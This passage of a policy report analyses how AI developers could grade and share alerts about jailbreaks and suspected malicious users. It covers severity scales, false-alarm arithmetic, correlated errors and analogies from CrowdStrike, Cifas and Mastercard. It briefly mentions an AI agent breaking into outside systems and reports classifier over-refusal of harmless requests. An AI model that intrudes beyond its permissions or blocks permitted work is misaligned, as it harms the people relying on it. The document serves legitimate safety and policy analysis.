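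The grade also ignores how badly a safeguard failed. Anthropic described Amazon's finding as routine defensive work within Fable's safety margin, but in July it listed exploit development among the "high-risk" activities it expects Fable to block. The two statements may be compatible, because a demonstration of one known flaw is much less dangerous than a usable weapon. But a jailbreak that gets past a classifier and produces something freely available is still a CJS-0, even though B and C would want to know about it in case the next person asks for something worse.

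On 12 June, nobody had published the comparison with other models. A rule that triggers action on the first day needs a provisional score for capability gain before anyone has run that comparison. If graders assumed the worst, they would restrict many harmless models, but if they assumed a score of 0, they would dismiss every new jailbreak until somebody proved it dangerous.

### Who assigns the grade

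The draft scale lets a developer grade jailbreaks of its own product. The rule against lowering a level helps only a little, because a developer that wants a low grade can give low scores on the axes. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors running their own vulnerability scores, as some do, and would prefer an independent body to own the scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale, so Anthropic doesn't control it alone. Herzog's support carries some weight, because a report by Amazon's researchers led to Fable's suspension. But Amazon also sells access to Fable, and all four companies would gain from a scale that rarely required them to withdraw anything.

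Publishing the reasons for a grade would make self-grading easier to check. FIRST, the international association of security response teams that owns CVSS, requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the values behind it. Under a similar rule for jailbreaks, Anthropic would publish its four scores and the models it used for comparison, and outsiders could repeat the tests. Some details would have to stay confidential while the jailbreak still worked, so a trusted tester would need to see them first.

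When developers share alerts, the same jailbreak may be more severe for one than for another. A's prompts might produce expert attack code on A's model but only a clumsy imitation on B's. Because the capability gain differs, the jailbreak could be a CJS-4 for A and a CJS-1 for B. B can use A's grade to decide how urgently to look, but not what to ultimately do.

B could treat A's grade as provisional. If A reports a CJS-4, B blocks the topic at once, runs the prompts on its own model and sends the results to an outside grader, who confirms or lifts the block. B might need only an afternoon to run the prompts, so the block could be short if the grader is quick. This arrangement takes the first decision away from B, which would lose money by blocking the topic, but still uses B's knowledge of its own model. However, A could shut down part of a rival's product for a day by exaggerating. Penalties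 for repeated overgrading would discourage this if the outside grader keeps a record.

Anthropic currently promises to act immediately only after it has confirmed a jailbreak's severity. It sets no time limit for confirming, so it could act an hour after the report or two weeks after. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate critical power grids or banking systems. A developer facing that should restrict first and confirm later, since a few hours of wrongly blocked requests would do little harm by comparison. A promise that begins after confirmation is better suited to less severe classes, such as CJS-2 or CJS-3.

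### What the scale leaves out

Graders measure capability gain against whatever is available at the time, so grades will tend to fall as AI models improve. This is sensible when one company is deciding whether to restrict its own model, because switching it off achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from five competitors.

This reasoning fails when all six companies use it. Suppose six models can each produce the same dangerous attack code after a jailbreak, and no other tool can. Each company compares its model with the other five, finds no capability gain and grades the jailbreak CJS-0. None of them restricts anything, although together they could remove the danger. When an alert goes to all six, the grader should leave the recipients' models out of the comparison and ask what attackers could still use if every recipient acted.

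This change probably wouldn't have altered the Fable grade, because a shared restriction among the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's pilot would have left the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 available. The change would matter for abilities that only the leading companies' models have, which is where coordinated action makes most sense.

The scale also covers only jailbreaks used for hacking. A grader can't use it for a jailbreak that reveals how to grow a dangerous virus, and the tools it uses as a baseline, such as vulnerability scanners, have no obvious counterpart in biology. It also doesn't cover agents that break into outside systems without a jailbreak, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, or a flag about a suspicious customer. The four axes could probably be adapted to biological weapons, but a mistake in grading capability gain would be harder to correct, because testing a virus in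 a laboratory is slower and more dangerous than running code.

### Lessons from CVSS

Vendors, security teams and regulators have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for nearly two decades to discuss how serious a software flaw is, on a scale from 0 to 10. Anthropic cites it as an example of the agreed standards that AI lacks.

The common criticism is that organisations treat the score as a measure of risk. A flaw that scores 9 may sit on a machine with no internet connection, where nobody has ever attacked it, while criminals use a flaw that scores 6 every day. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that the US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now uses a decision framework called SSVC.

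The users are partly at fault. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* includes "threat" values that change over time, and a score falls if nobody has exploited the flaw or published attack code for it. But for years the federal government and many companies set repair deadlines from the base score, which leaves out the threat values. They could have combined it with a forecast such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited within 30 days. Resilient Cyber says organisations that rely on those forecasts can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

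The CJS scale avoids some of this trouble because ease of weaponization and discoverability affect how soon an attack could happen. But graders don't have to consider whether anyone is using the jailbreak or what the jailbroken model can access. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Before choosing a response, a developer could also check whether anyone is exploiting the jailbreak and whether the model has tools that could turn its answers into actions. If both were true, B might restrict the agent's tools at CJS-3 and leave the chatbot running.

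### Adoption and rival proposals

In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft, and by early December there was no public sign of a final version or of another developer using it. Anthropic has asked for criticism and says the government gave feedback on the draft. It also runs a programme through which security researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable. The Executive Brief's *White House and Anthropic pivot from export controls to AI security benchmarks* summarises a POLITICO report from June that the White House and Anthropic were working on benchmarks that might guide government intervention, but no agreed threshold for intervention has become public.

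CNAS proposed on 26 June that the government grade the severity of jailbreaks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive each jailbreak, reproduce it, try variants and test it on models from across the industry. They would grade it on how many subjects it works for, whether it works in long tasks by agents as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. Responses would range from a patch, through checks on users' identities, to cutting off public access. This would avoid self-grading, add the missing question about agents, and give officials the comparison with other models before they acted. CNAS doesn't say how long the process should take, and a thorough assessment could be too slow for a jailbreak that criminals are already using.

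OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, is developing a broader system, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which also covers data poisoning and misaligned agents. It had reached version 0.8 when the newsletter Resilient Cyber described it. The newsletter's author helped found the project and thinks a jailbreak scale would fit most naturally there. MLCommons' *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* instead grades a whole system by how much more often it gives unsafe answers under known attacks than in normal use. That grade could help a customer choose a model, but it wouldn't show B how to respond to A's alert.

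The rival that differs most from Anthropic's scale in its treatment of shared weaknesses comes from 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak works on, BM is the share of tested models it works on, RT is the share of subjects it works for, and FD reflects how dangerous the output is. Each runs from 0 to 1. A jailbreak that works on every model tested from every company earns 4 points from BV and BM, while one that works on 6 of 31 models, all from one of five companies, earns about 0.8.

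A weakness that every company shares therefore raises 0DIN's score but can lower the CJS level, because an attacker who can get the same output elsewhere gains less from any one model. The CJS approach is more useful for a company deciding alone whether to withdraw a product. But when A is deciding whether to wake the security teams at B and C, the number of companies affected matters more, and the CJS scale has no axis for it.

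## The arithmetic of false alarms

A severity level describes how bad a danger would be if the alert were right. Before acting, a developer also needs to estimate how likely the alert is to be right and how much harm acting on a false alarm would do. A short calculation connects these estimates and shows why people who agree on the facts can still disagree about automatic action.

### When to act before reviewing

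Suppose B receives an alert and can either restrict at once or wait for its own review. Let p be the chance that the alert is true. If it is true, B avoids some harm, L, by restricting before the review instead of after it. If it is false, B loses some value, C, by restricting something harmless until the review ends.

Acting at once therefore gains L with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

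p > C / (C + L).

If L and C are equal, B should act when the alert is more likely true than false. If L is 99 times C, a 1% chance that the alert is true is enough. L has to be net of what honest users lose when B blocks a function that really is dangerous.

Doctors have a rule of the same form. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor should treat when the chance of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the formula above. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) later extended the model to two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. A developer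 could handle alerts the same way, logging the least plausible ones without a review to save staff time.

Faster review lowers both L and C, because both build up during the review. Suppose a block prevents $50,000 of harm a day if the alert is true and costs $10,000 a day if it is false. Cutting the review from ten days to one reduces L from $500,000 to $50,000 and C from $100,000 to $10,000. The threshold stays at about 17%, but a mistake in either direction costs a tenth as much.

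The threshold does move if the harm or the cost is spread unevenly over time. An attacker with a working exploit may do all the damage in the first hour. Faster review then lowers C but barely reduces L, which strengthens the case for acting before the review. B also has to guess how long the review will take, and a guess of one weekend would have badly underestimated C for Fable, which was offline for nearly three weeks.

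B may also pay all of C but suffer only part of L. If C is $1 million and L is $10 million, the threshold for society is about 9%. If B would suffer only a tenth of the harm, its own threshold is 50%. An honest reviewer at B who puts the danger at 30% would therefore keep the model running, even though restricting it would be better for society as a whole. So the earlier worry about commercial bias applies even if everyone at B reads the evidence correctly.

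Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same uncertainty twice, which would be easy to do here. If "true" means that a jailbreak gives dangerous help, L should be reduced to allow for the chance that nobody uses it. If "true" means that somebody will use it in an attack, p already includes that chance, and L should be the full damage. A reviewer who uses the reduced L with the p that already includes that chance will act too rarely.

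### Why most flags can be false

Applying the rule requires a value for p, which people tend to guess far too high when the danger is rare. In an invented example, a developer has one million users, 100 of them malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless users | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

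Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are true, so p is about 0.9%. At that rate, immediately suspending every flagged account passes the test only if L is more than about 105 times C. It passes if L is 1,000 times C, because the threshold is then about 0.1%, but fails if L is 10 times C, because the threshold is then about 9%. A flag this reliable could therefore justify immediate suspension if the classifier detects people building weapons, but not if it detects spammers.

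Even if the classifier caught all 100 malicious users, p would rise only to 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise p to 8.7%, just short of the 9% threshold.

Computer security ran into this problem long ago. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. If a detector catches every intrusion and falsely flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it falsely flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit the performance of such systems.

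A shared alert should be more reliable than a raw classifier flag, because A's staff have presumably looked at the case before sending it. If they check all 10,094 flags, make errors at the same rates as the classifier, and their mistakes are independent of the classifier's, about 90 malicious and 100 harmless users remain, and p rises to 47%. But at ten minutes a flag, the check would take one person about 42 working weeks, and A would be tempted to skip it. B therefore needs to know whether anyone at A read the case.

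### Published error rates for misuse detection

No developer appears to have published how often shared alerts turn out to be right. The available figures are mostly for classifiers and bans within a single company, and they vary greatly depending on the material.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested safety classifiers designed to stop universal jailbreaks. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. Larger classifiers made fewer errors, and current systems may do better than those tested in January 2025. Still, a 26% rate in the example above would produce about 260,000 false flags instead of 9,999, many of them on questions from the scientists with the best reasons to ask.

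More recent models also differ widely. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to screen toxin and harmless sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. Haiku 4.5 refused neither kind, so it produced no false alarms and no warnings. The paper points out that a refusal isn't a finding that a sequence is dangerous. If a developer treated refusals as flags anyway, and one sequence in 10,000 were a toxin, only about 0.1% of Opus 4.8's flags would point to actual toxins.

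Anthropic deliberately accepted a very high false-positive rate for Fable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic. L was so large that even a tiny p justified a block. C was fairly small, since blocked questions went to a less capable model instead of going unanswered. In August Anthropic narrowed the classifier and cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests, while checking that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. By that later standard, most of the original blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic doesn't regard the launch as a mistake, because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

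Account bans give a rough measure of how often users are wrongly flagged. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals. Successful appeals amount to about 0.4% of bans and nearly 11% of appeals. The true error rate probably lies between these figures, because many wrongly banned people never appeal, and people who appeal are more likely to be innocent than the average banned user. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, when about 4% of appeals succeeded. The higher success rate in 2026 could mean that bans became less accurate or that reviewers became more generous. Either way, 42,000 wrong bans is a large number for other developers to copy.

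### One alert and five developers

Suppose A's alert goes to five developers with similar models, who each review it and have a 20% chance of misjudging it, independently of the others. If the alert is true, the chance that all five restrict access is 0.8^5, or about 33%, which leaves about a 67% chance that at least one keeps access open. If the alert is false, all five restrict access only if they all misjudge it, and the chance of that is 0.2^5, or 0.032%. Under an automatic rule, all five restrict access after every alert, whether it is true or false.

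These figures illustrate the main disagreement over automatic action. Someone worried about a homemade virus will focus on the 67%, because one open model may be all the attacker needs. Someone who expects most alerts to resemble Amazon's report on Fable will focus on the jump from 0.032% to 100%. They can accept the same error rate for reviewers and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about p, L and C.

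After a false alert, a developer that doesn't restrict access does some good, because a hospital's security team or a customer banned by other developers can keep working with its model.

The 67% exaggerates the problem for harms that add up, such as fraud, because on average four in five developers still restrict after a true alert.

A provisional restriction closes all five models during the reviews, which prevents the harm from delay. But if each company then decides for itself whether to reopen, the 67% figure applies again as soon as the reviews end. To avoid that, the developers would need a shared reviewer or a joint decision.

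A joint decision would use the five reviews much better. Suppose all five developers restrict whenever at least three of them think they should. If each errs independently 20% of the time, the group would misjudge about 5.8% of alerts, whether true or false. The developers would have to wait for three votes and then obey a majority of their competitors, but they would avoid the 67% risk and the certain shutdown.

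### When developers make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that the companies make mistakes independently, which is unlikely. The five companies would read the same alert, so if A left out an important fact, all five could go wrong together. They also hire from the same small field and may use similar AI systems to sort alerts.

In a simple model, all five developers reach the same judgement, right or wrong, on a fraction r of alerts and judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two developers' errors is then r.

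| Correlation (r) | True alert: at least one leaves access open | False alert: all five restrict | Majority vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.03% | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 4% | 8.6% |
| 0.77 | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When the developers' judgements are correlated, they more often restrict together, which makes separate reviews safer after a true alert but worse after a false one. Even at a correlation of 0.2, the chance that all five wrongly shut down after a false alert is more than 100 times higher than with independent judgements. Voting also loses most of its advantage, and at a correlation of 1 five reviews are no better than one.

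The two middle values come from research on forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions about events with known outcomes, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. He cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If developers leave the judgement to their own models, they may lose much of the benefit of asking several companies. But these are older models forecasting world events, and nobody knows whether this figure holds for judging jailbreaks.

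*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a larger scale, with over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so improving the models may not make their errors independent.

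Their hiring experiment resembles the five-developer case. They simulated employers that each use a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings were independent. Similarly, a user who looks suspicious to one developer's model could look suspicious to all the other developers' models.

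*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters and did no better as a group than one agent alone.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such estimates depend on what the analyst counts as independence. Models may agree on wrong answers because some questions are hard, and the apparent excess of agreement can almost vanish once the analyst allows for this. The objection matters much less here than it would in an argument that similar training is to blame, because if five developers all misread a hard alert, they will all restrict, whatever the reason for the error. But it affects the remedy, since hiring more varied reviewers won't help much if the alert itself is misleading.

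### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

An automatic rule is designed to make all recipients respond to an alert in the same way, so if one is wrong, they all are. The best-known example of the harm this can cause comes from CrowdStrike, the security company that later helped draft SAFE. Its Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack, and the company frequently sends it files describing new attack behaviour. CrowdStrike releases these files quickly so that customers are protected before attackers reach them.

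CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of file that had 21 fields, when the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Tests and earlier files had not exposed the problem because they accepted anything in the 21st field. On 19 July 2024 a new file required a specific value there. The software tried to read a 21st value beyond the end of its data, and Windows crashed.

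The faulty file was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the failure grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and cut customers off from healthcare and banking services. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the company withdrew the file.

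CrowdStrike already had a safer procedure for its main software. Its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* describes how new versions went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The rapid files, which reached customers fastest, skipped these stages. They also hadn't gone through the same internal tests and reviews, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

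After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for the rapid files too. Each new file goes to a small test group, then to larger and larger groups. Between groups, CrowdStrike checks for crashes or a surge of false detections, and it can reverse the release if it finds either. Customers can now decide where and when to install the files.

The comparison with AI alerts is imperfect. The fault was in the file's format, and CrowdStrike may have been right about the attack the file described. The damage was unusually hard to reverse because technicians had to repair many crashed computers by hand, whereas an AI developer can lift a block on its own servers. And the outage was one failure among a great many updates that worked, so it is weak evidence that automatic distribution does more harm than good.

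It does give B a strong reason to introduce blocks in stages. B could apply A's block to 1% of its traffic for an hour, see which requests it stops, and then extend it to all traffic. Most jailbreaks would do little extra harm in that hour. During an attack on a power grid, an hour's delay might do too much harm, and B should then apply the block to all traffic immediately and accept the risk that it is a bad one.

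### Alarm fatigue

Too many false alerts also make people worse at recognising true ones, so the error rate in the example would not stay at 20%. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm. Hospitals have the most evidence of this.

Monitors in intensive care units sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or another measurement leaves a set range. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms were false, and nurses had to respond to an average of 150 to 400 per patient per day. Some nurses ignored the alarms or wrongly switched them off. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* describes a US survey of more than 1,300 hospital workers, 78% of whom said that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead staff to disable alarms.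 The Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related deaths, according to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on how "false" is defined. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study that classed 70.8% of alarms as valid and 15.3% as false. But an alarm can correctly report a brief change in heart rate that needs no treatment. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* therefore classifies alarms by whether they call for action, and reports that less than 23% do. Developers should likewise record whether an alert was accurate separately from whether it called for action, because a jailbreak report can be accurate and still require nothing of B.

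Alert fatigue weakens the case for both human review and automatic action. Tired reviewers will dismiss some real dangers, as Anthropic's did when they took correct flags for false positives. An automatic rule that keeps blocking harmless requests gives the people who run it a reason to turn it off. The hospital figures probably overstate the risk of fatigue for a channel that carries a few carefully checked alerts a month, but they are a much better guide to what would happen if developers forwarded every classifier flag.

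Staff can also weaken a rule without turning it off. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studied public collections of detection rules that many organisations use, and found that exceptions made to reduce false alarms tend to become permanent. One rule ignores everything in "Program Files", the Windows folder that holds most installed software. Its maintainer left a note telling users to narrow the exception to the few programs that needed it, but the exception stayed unchanged for three and a half years, and everyone who installed the rule inherited it. Developers that shared automatic blocks could pass on the same kind of gap, and an attacker who found it in one company's defences could expect to find it in the others'.

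## Shared alerts about users

Developers already share information about people they have banned, though none has publicly said that it automatically closes accounts because of another developer's report. If several developers wrongly ban someone, that person has to persuade each of them separately, perhaps without knowing what the first one's accusation was. Banks and card companies have kept shared lists of suspects for decades, and their experience suggests that when one developer bans a user, another should review that user's account but not close it because of the ban alone.

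### What developers share after a ban

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company banned a group of Russian-speaking users who were developing malware, then "shared relevant indicators with industry partners". Indicators are traces, such as internet addresses, web domains or email addresses, that might help another company recognise the same people or activity. OpenAI did much the same with a Korean-language group. It doesn't name the partners or report what they did with the information.

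There is good evidence that the same people use several companies' models. In 2024 OpenAI banned the actor behind a covert influence campaign it called A2Z. The next year Anthropic exposed a campaign linked to the same actor, and OpenAI says Anthropic's reporting enabled it to make the connection. A private alert in 2024 might have led Anthropic to the campaign sooner. Another group used ChatGPT for phishing emails and malware, and asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with the Chinese model DeepSeek.

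A shared ban would not stop everyone, because people can run AI models on their own computers, where no developer can ban them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to use ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead anyway and that the wider operation ran AI models on its own computers.

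Sharing alerts is most useful against a lone person planning serious harm. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that OpenAI had banned users over questions about biological weapons and poisons without telling the police. OpenAI says it reports imminent and credible risks of harm. It isn't publicly known whether other developers heard about these users. If they didn't, any of the banned users could have opened an account with another developer the same day.

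But most suspicious activity is far less obviously dangerous than a request for a bioweapon. OpenAI puts a meaningful share of it in a "gray zone" of requests to translate a text, modify some code or build a website, which may be innocent or part of a crime. It therefore judges users by patterns of behaviour over time, which B would learn very little about from a few forwarded prompts.

### Distillation campaigns

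The best-documented cases of developers sharing information about users concern distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Adversarial distillation means querying a rival's model on a huge scale, against its terms of use, to train a copy.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of such attacks on Claude. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax allegedly held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic says it is sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. In some cases, partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic identify who was behind the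 accounts.

In April 2026 it emerged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also sharing information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI confirmed this, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The companies argue that copied models lose the safeguards of the originals. They also have money at stake, since US officials reportedly estimate that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. A channel built for safety alerts now carries alerts about customers who are commercial rivals, and a joint refusal to serve those customers could raise group-boycott concerns under competition law.

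In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) favoured sharing threat intelligence to counter distillation because it also helps against other kinds of misuse. She warned that some other measures could backfire, for instance by making American companies less competitive.

Distillation is also hard to catch with a rule that judges accounts one at a time. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write that. The prompt becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that every common method has benign uses. For example, researchers often ask a strong model to grade a weaker one's answers, and a distiller may do the same to extract the strong model's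 reasoning. If A alerts B to a single account from such a campaign, B may find a customer who appears to be doing ordinary research.

The accounts often belong to resellers. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with the distillation traffic mixed in among unrelated customers' requests. If B closed every account that shared the network's internet addresses, it would cut off those customers too. The distillers would soon be back. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* points out that they replace banned accounts within hours. It argues that the companies' defences are little more than triage and calls for government sanctions on the Chinese developers.

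Automatic bans do less to well-organised offenders, who have thousands of spare accounts, than to an amateur with one account or someone developer A has flagged by mistake.

### What a match proves

Developers tend to describe what they share as "indicators", which sounds safer than a list of names. It often is, because B can load a malicious web domain into its defences without accusing any particular customer. But some indicators lead straight to a person, and each can mislead B in its own way:

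| What A sends | What a match at B shows | How B could get the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Both users connected through the same point | A university, an office or a privacy service may put thousands of people behind one address |
| Payment card | The same card paid for both accounts | Somebody stole the card, or a relative used it |
| Email address | The same address appears on both accounts | A criminal took over the mailbox, or A never checked who owned it |
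| Name | Two customers have the same name | They are different people |
| Pattern of prompts | Two customers make similar requests | One of them is a security researcher |

Two matches of different kinds are much better evidence than one. For the phishing group, OpenAI had two matches between activity on its own service and outside evidence. It noted that at least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The way the group wrote its code also overlapped with outside researchers' reports on its malware.

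An email address or an internet address can also count as personal data under European law if it can be linked to an individual, so leaving out the name doesn't exempt a developer from privacy law. The Frontier Model Forum lets members use shared information for "threat actor profiling", but only for safety and security. A profile that starts as a list of indicators may well end up including a person's name. Anthropic, for example, says it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers.

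### Cifas markers

Cifas, a British non-profit, runs the National Fraud Database, in which banks, lenders, insurers, phone companies and other members record people they believe to be fraudsters. An entry is called a marker, and a marker for fraud by the account holder normally stays for six years.

A member can file a marker only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime. Its evidence must be "clear, relevant and rigorous" and should be good enough for the member to report the person to the police with confidence. The conduct must also fit one of Cifas's defined categories, and the member must normally have refused or withdrawn a product because of it. A bank therefore can't file a marker just to have others monitor a customer it finds suspicious.

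Under Cifas's rules, other members are supposed to treat the marker as a reason to look further, and may not refuse an applicant merely because of it. A similar arrangement, with non-binding alerts and a duty to review, would suit AI developers. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a member has properly reviewed a case. A bank could glance at the file for two minutes and refuse the applicant anyway. People with markers often complain that they have lost their accounts and can't open new ones.

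Someone who wants to challenge a marker first complains to the company that filed it, and can then ask Cifas to review the case. If the company is a financial firm, they can also take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and can order the firm to remove the marker.

Many of the ombudsman's published decisions concern suspected money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The bank must show that fraudulent money reached the account and have strong evidence that the customer knew the payment was, or might be, illegitimate. The ombudsman has ordered banks to remove markers when they could show only that the money arrived, since a person can receive stolen money without knowing it. It has let markers stand when a customer's story didn't fit the bank's records.

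The same two questions apply to a flagged AI user. A's logs may prove that somebody used the man's account to write attack code against hospital networks, but not that he wrote the prompts himself or that he wasn't testing a hospital's defences at its request. Anthropic couldn't gather police-quality evidence on each of the millions of accounts it bans, many of which presumably belong to spammers or to people in unsupported countries. Under a Cifas-like standard, only a tiny fraction of bans would become shared flags.

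### Mastercard's MATCH list

MATCH, which stands for Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants, lists businesses whose banks have stopped processing their card payments. A bank that drops a merchant for specified reasons, such as fraud, too many disputed payments or a breach of the card-security rules, must add it to the list within five days. Other banks must check the list before they take on a new merchant. An entry lasts five years and names the principal owners, so it can also affect their next business.

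Formally, MATCH only provides information. Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures*, each bank decides whether to accept a listed merchant, and Mastercard doesn't verify what banks report. In practice, banks commonly refuse listed merchants, and payment companies warn that a listing makes it very hard to take cards. Nobody seems to publish the proportion of listed merchants that banks accept, so the usual description of MATCH as a blacklist is based mostly on accounts from merchants, lawyers and payment firms.

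Those accounts are plausible given the banks' incentives. A bank that accepts a listed shop may have to cover the losses and explain why it ignored a warning if the shop turns out to be fraudulent, whereas a bank that turns away an honest shop loses only a little revenue and probably never hears about it again.

AI developers would have the same incentives with users. A company might dismiss an alert about a model to protect a valuable product, but a single user may be worth only $20 a month to B. If B keeps him and he attacks a hospital, reporters will ask why it did nothing after A's warning, but hardly anyone will write about a harmless customer whom B dropped. B's commercial interests therefore favour a ban, and bans after non-binding alerts could become automatic in practice without anyone having agreed to a rule.

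Mistakes in MATCH are also hard to fix. A merchant generally has to persuade the bank that closed its account and listed it to request the entry's removal. The only accepted grounds are that the bank made an error or that a merchant listed for poor card security has since met the standard.

### The father who lost his Google account

On a Friday night in February 2021, during the pandemic, a father in San Francisco noticed that his young son's penis was swollen and painful. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal*, by Kashmir Hill (The New York Times, August 2022), calls him only Mark. A nurse asked the parents to send photographs before an emergency video consultation the next morning, and Mark took them on his Android phone. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

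Mark's phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account over "harmful content" that might be illegal. He lost his email, his contacts and the photographs of his son's first years. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his number and couldn't receive the security codes he needed to log in to other services.

Mark asked for a review and explained the infection. Google refused a few days later without giving reasons. It had also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained his searches, messages, location history and files under a warrant. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred and tried to contact Mark, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned by post in December 2021 that the police had investigated and cleared him.

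When Mark asked the investigator to tell Google, the investigator replied that he couldn't help. Mark then sent Google the police report himself. Google still didn't restore his account, and later notified him that it would be permanently deleted. A lawsuit would have cost about $7,000, and he decided it wasn't worth it.

Google stood by its decision. Its head of child safety told Hill that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. They had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark thought must have been an innocent family moment. The case weakens the assumption that human review prevents such mistakes, although the reviewers saw only the images and not the nurse's request. Hill also found a father in Houston with a very similar experience, but two cases can't show how often this happens.

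Only Google banned Mark, but his account controlled access to so much else that the effect was close to a shared ban. If Google had sent his name to five other companies, he would have needed to send the police report to all of them, and he might not have known who they were.

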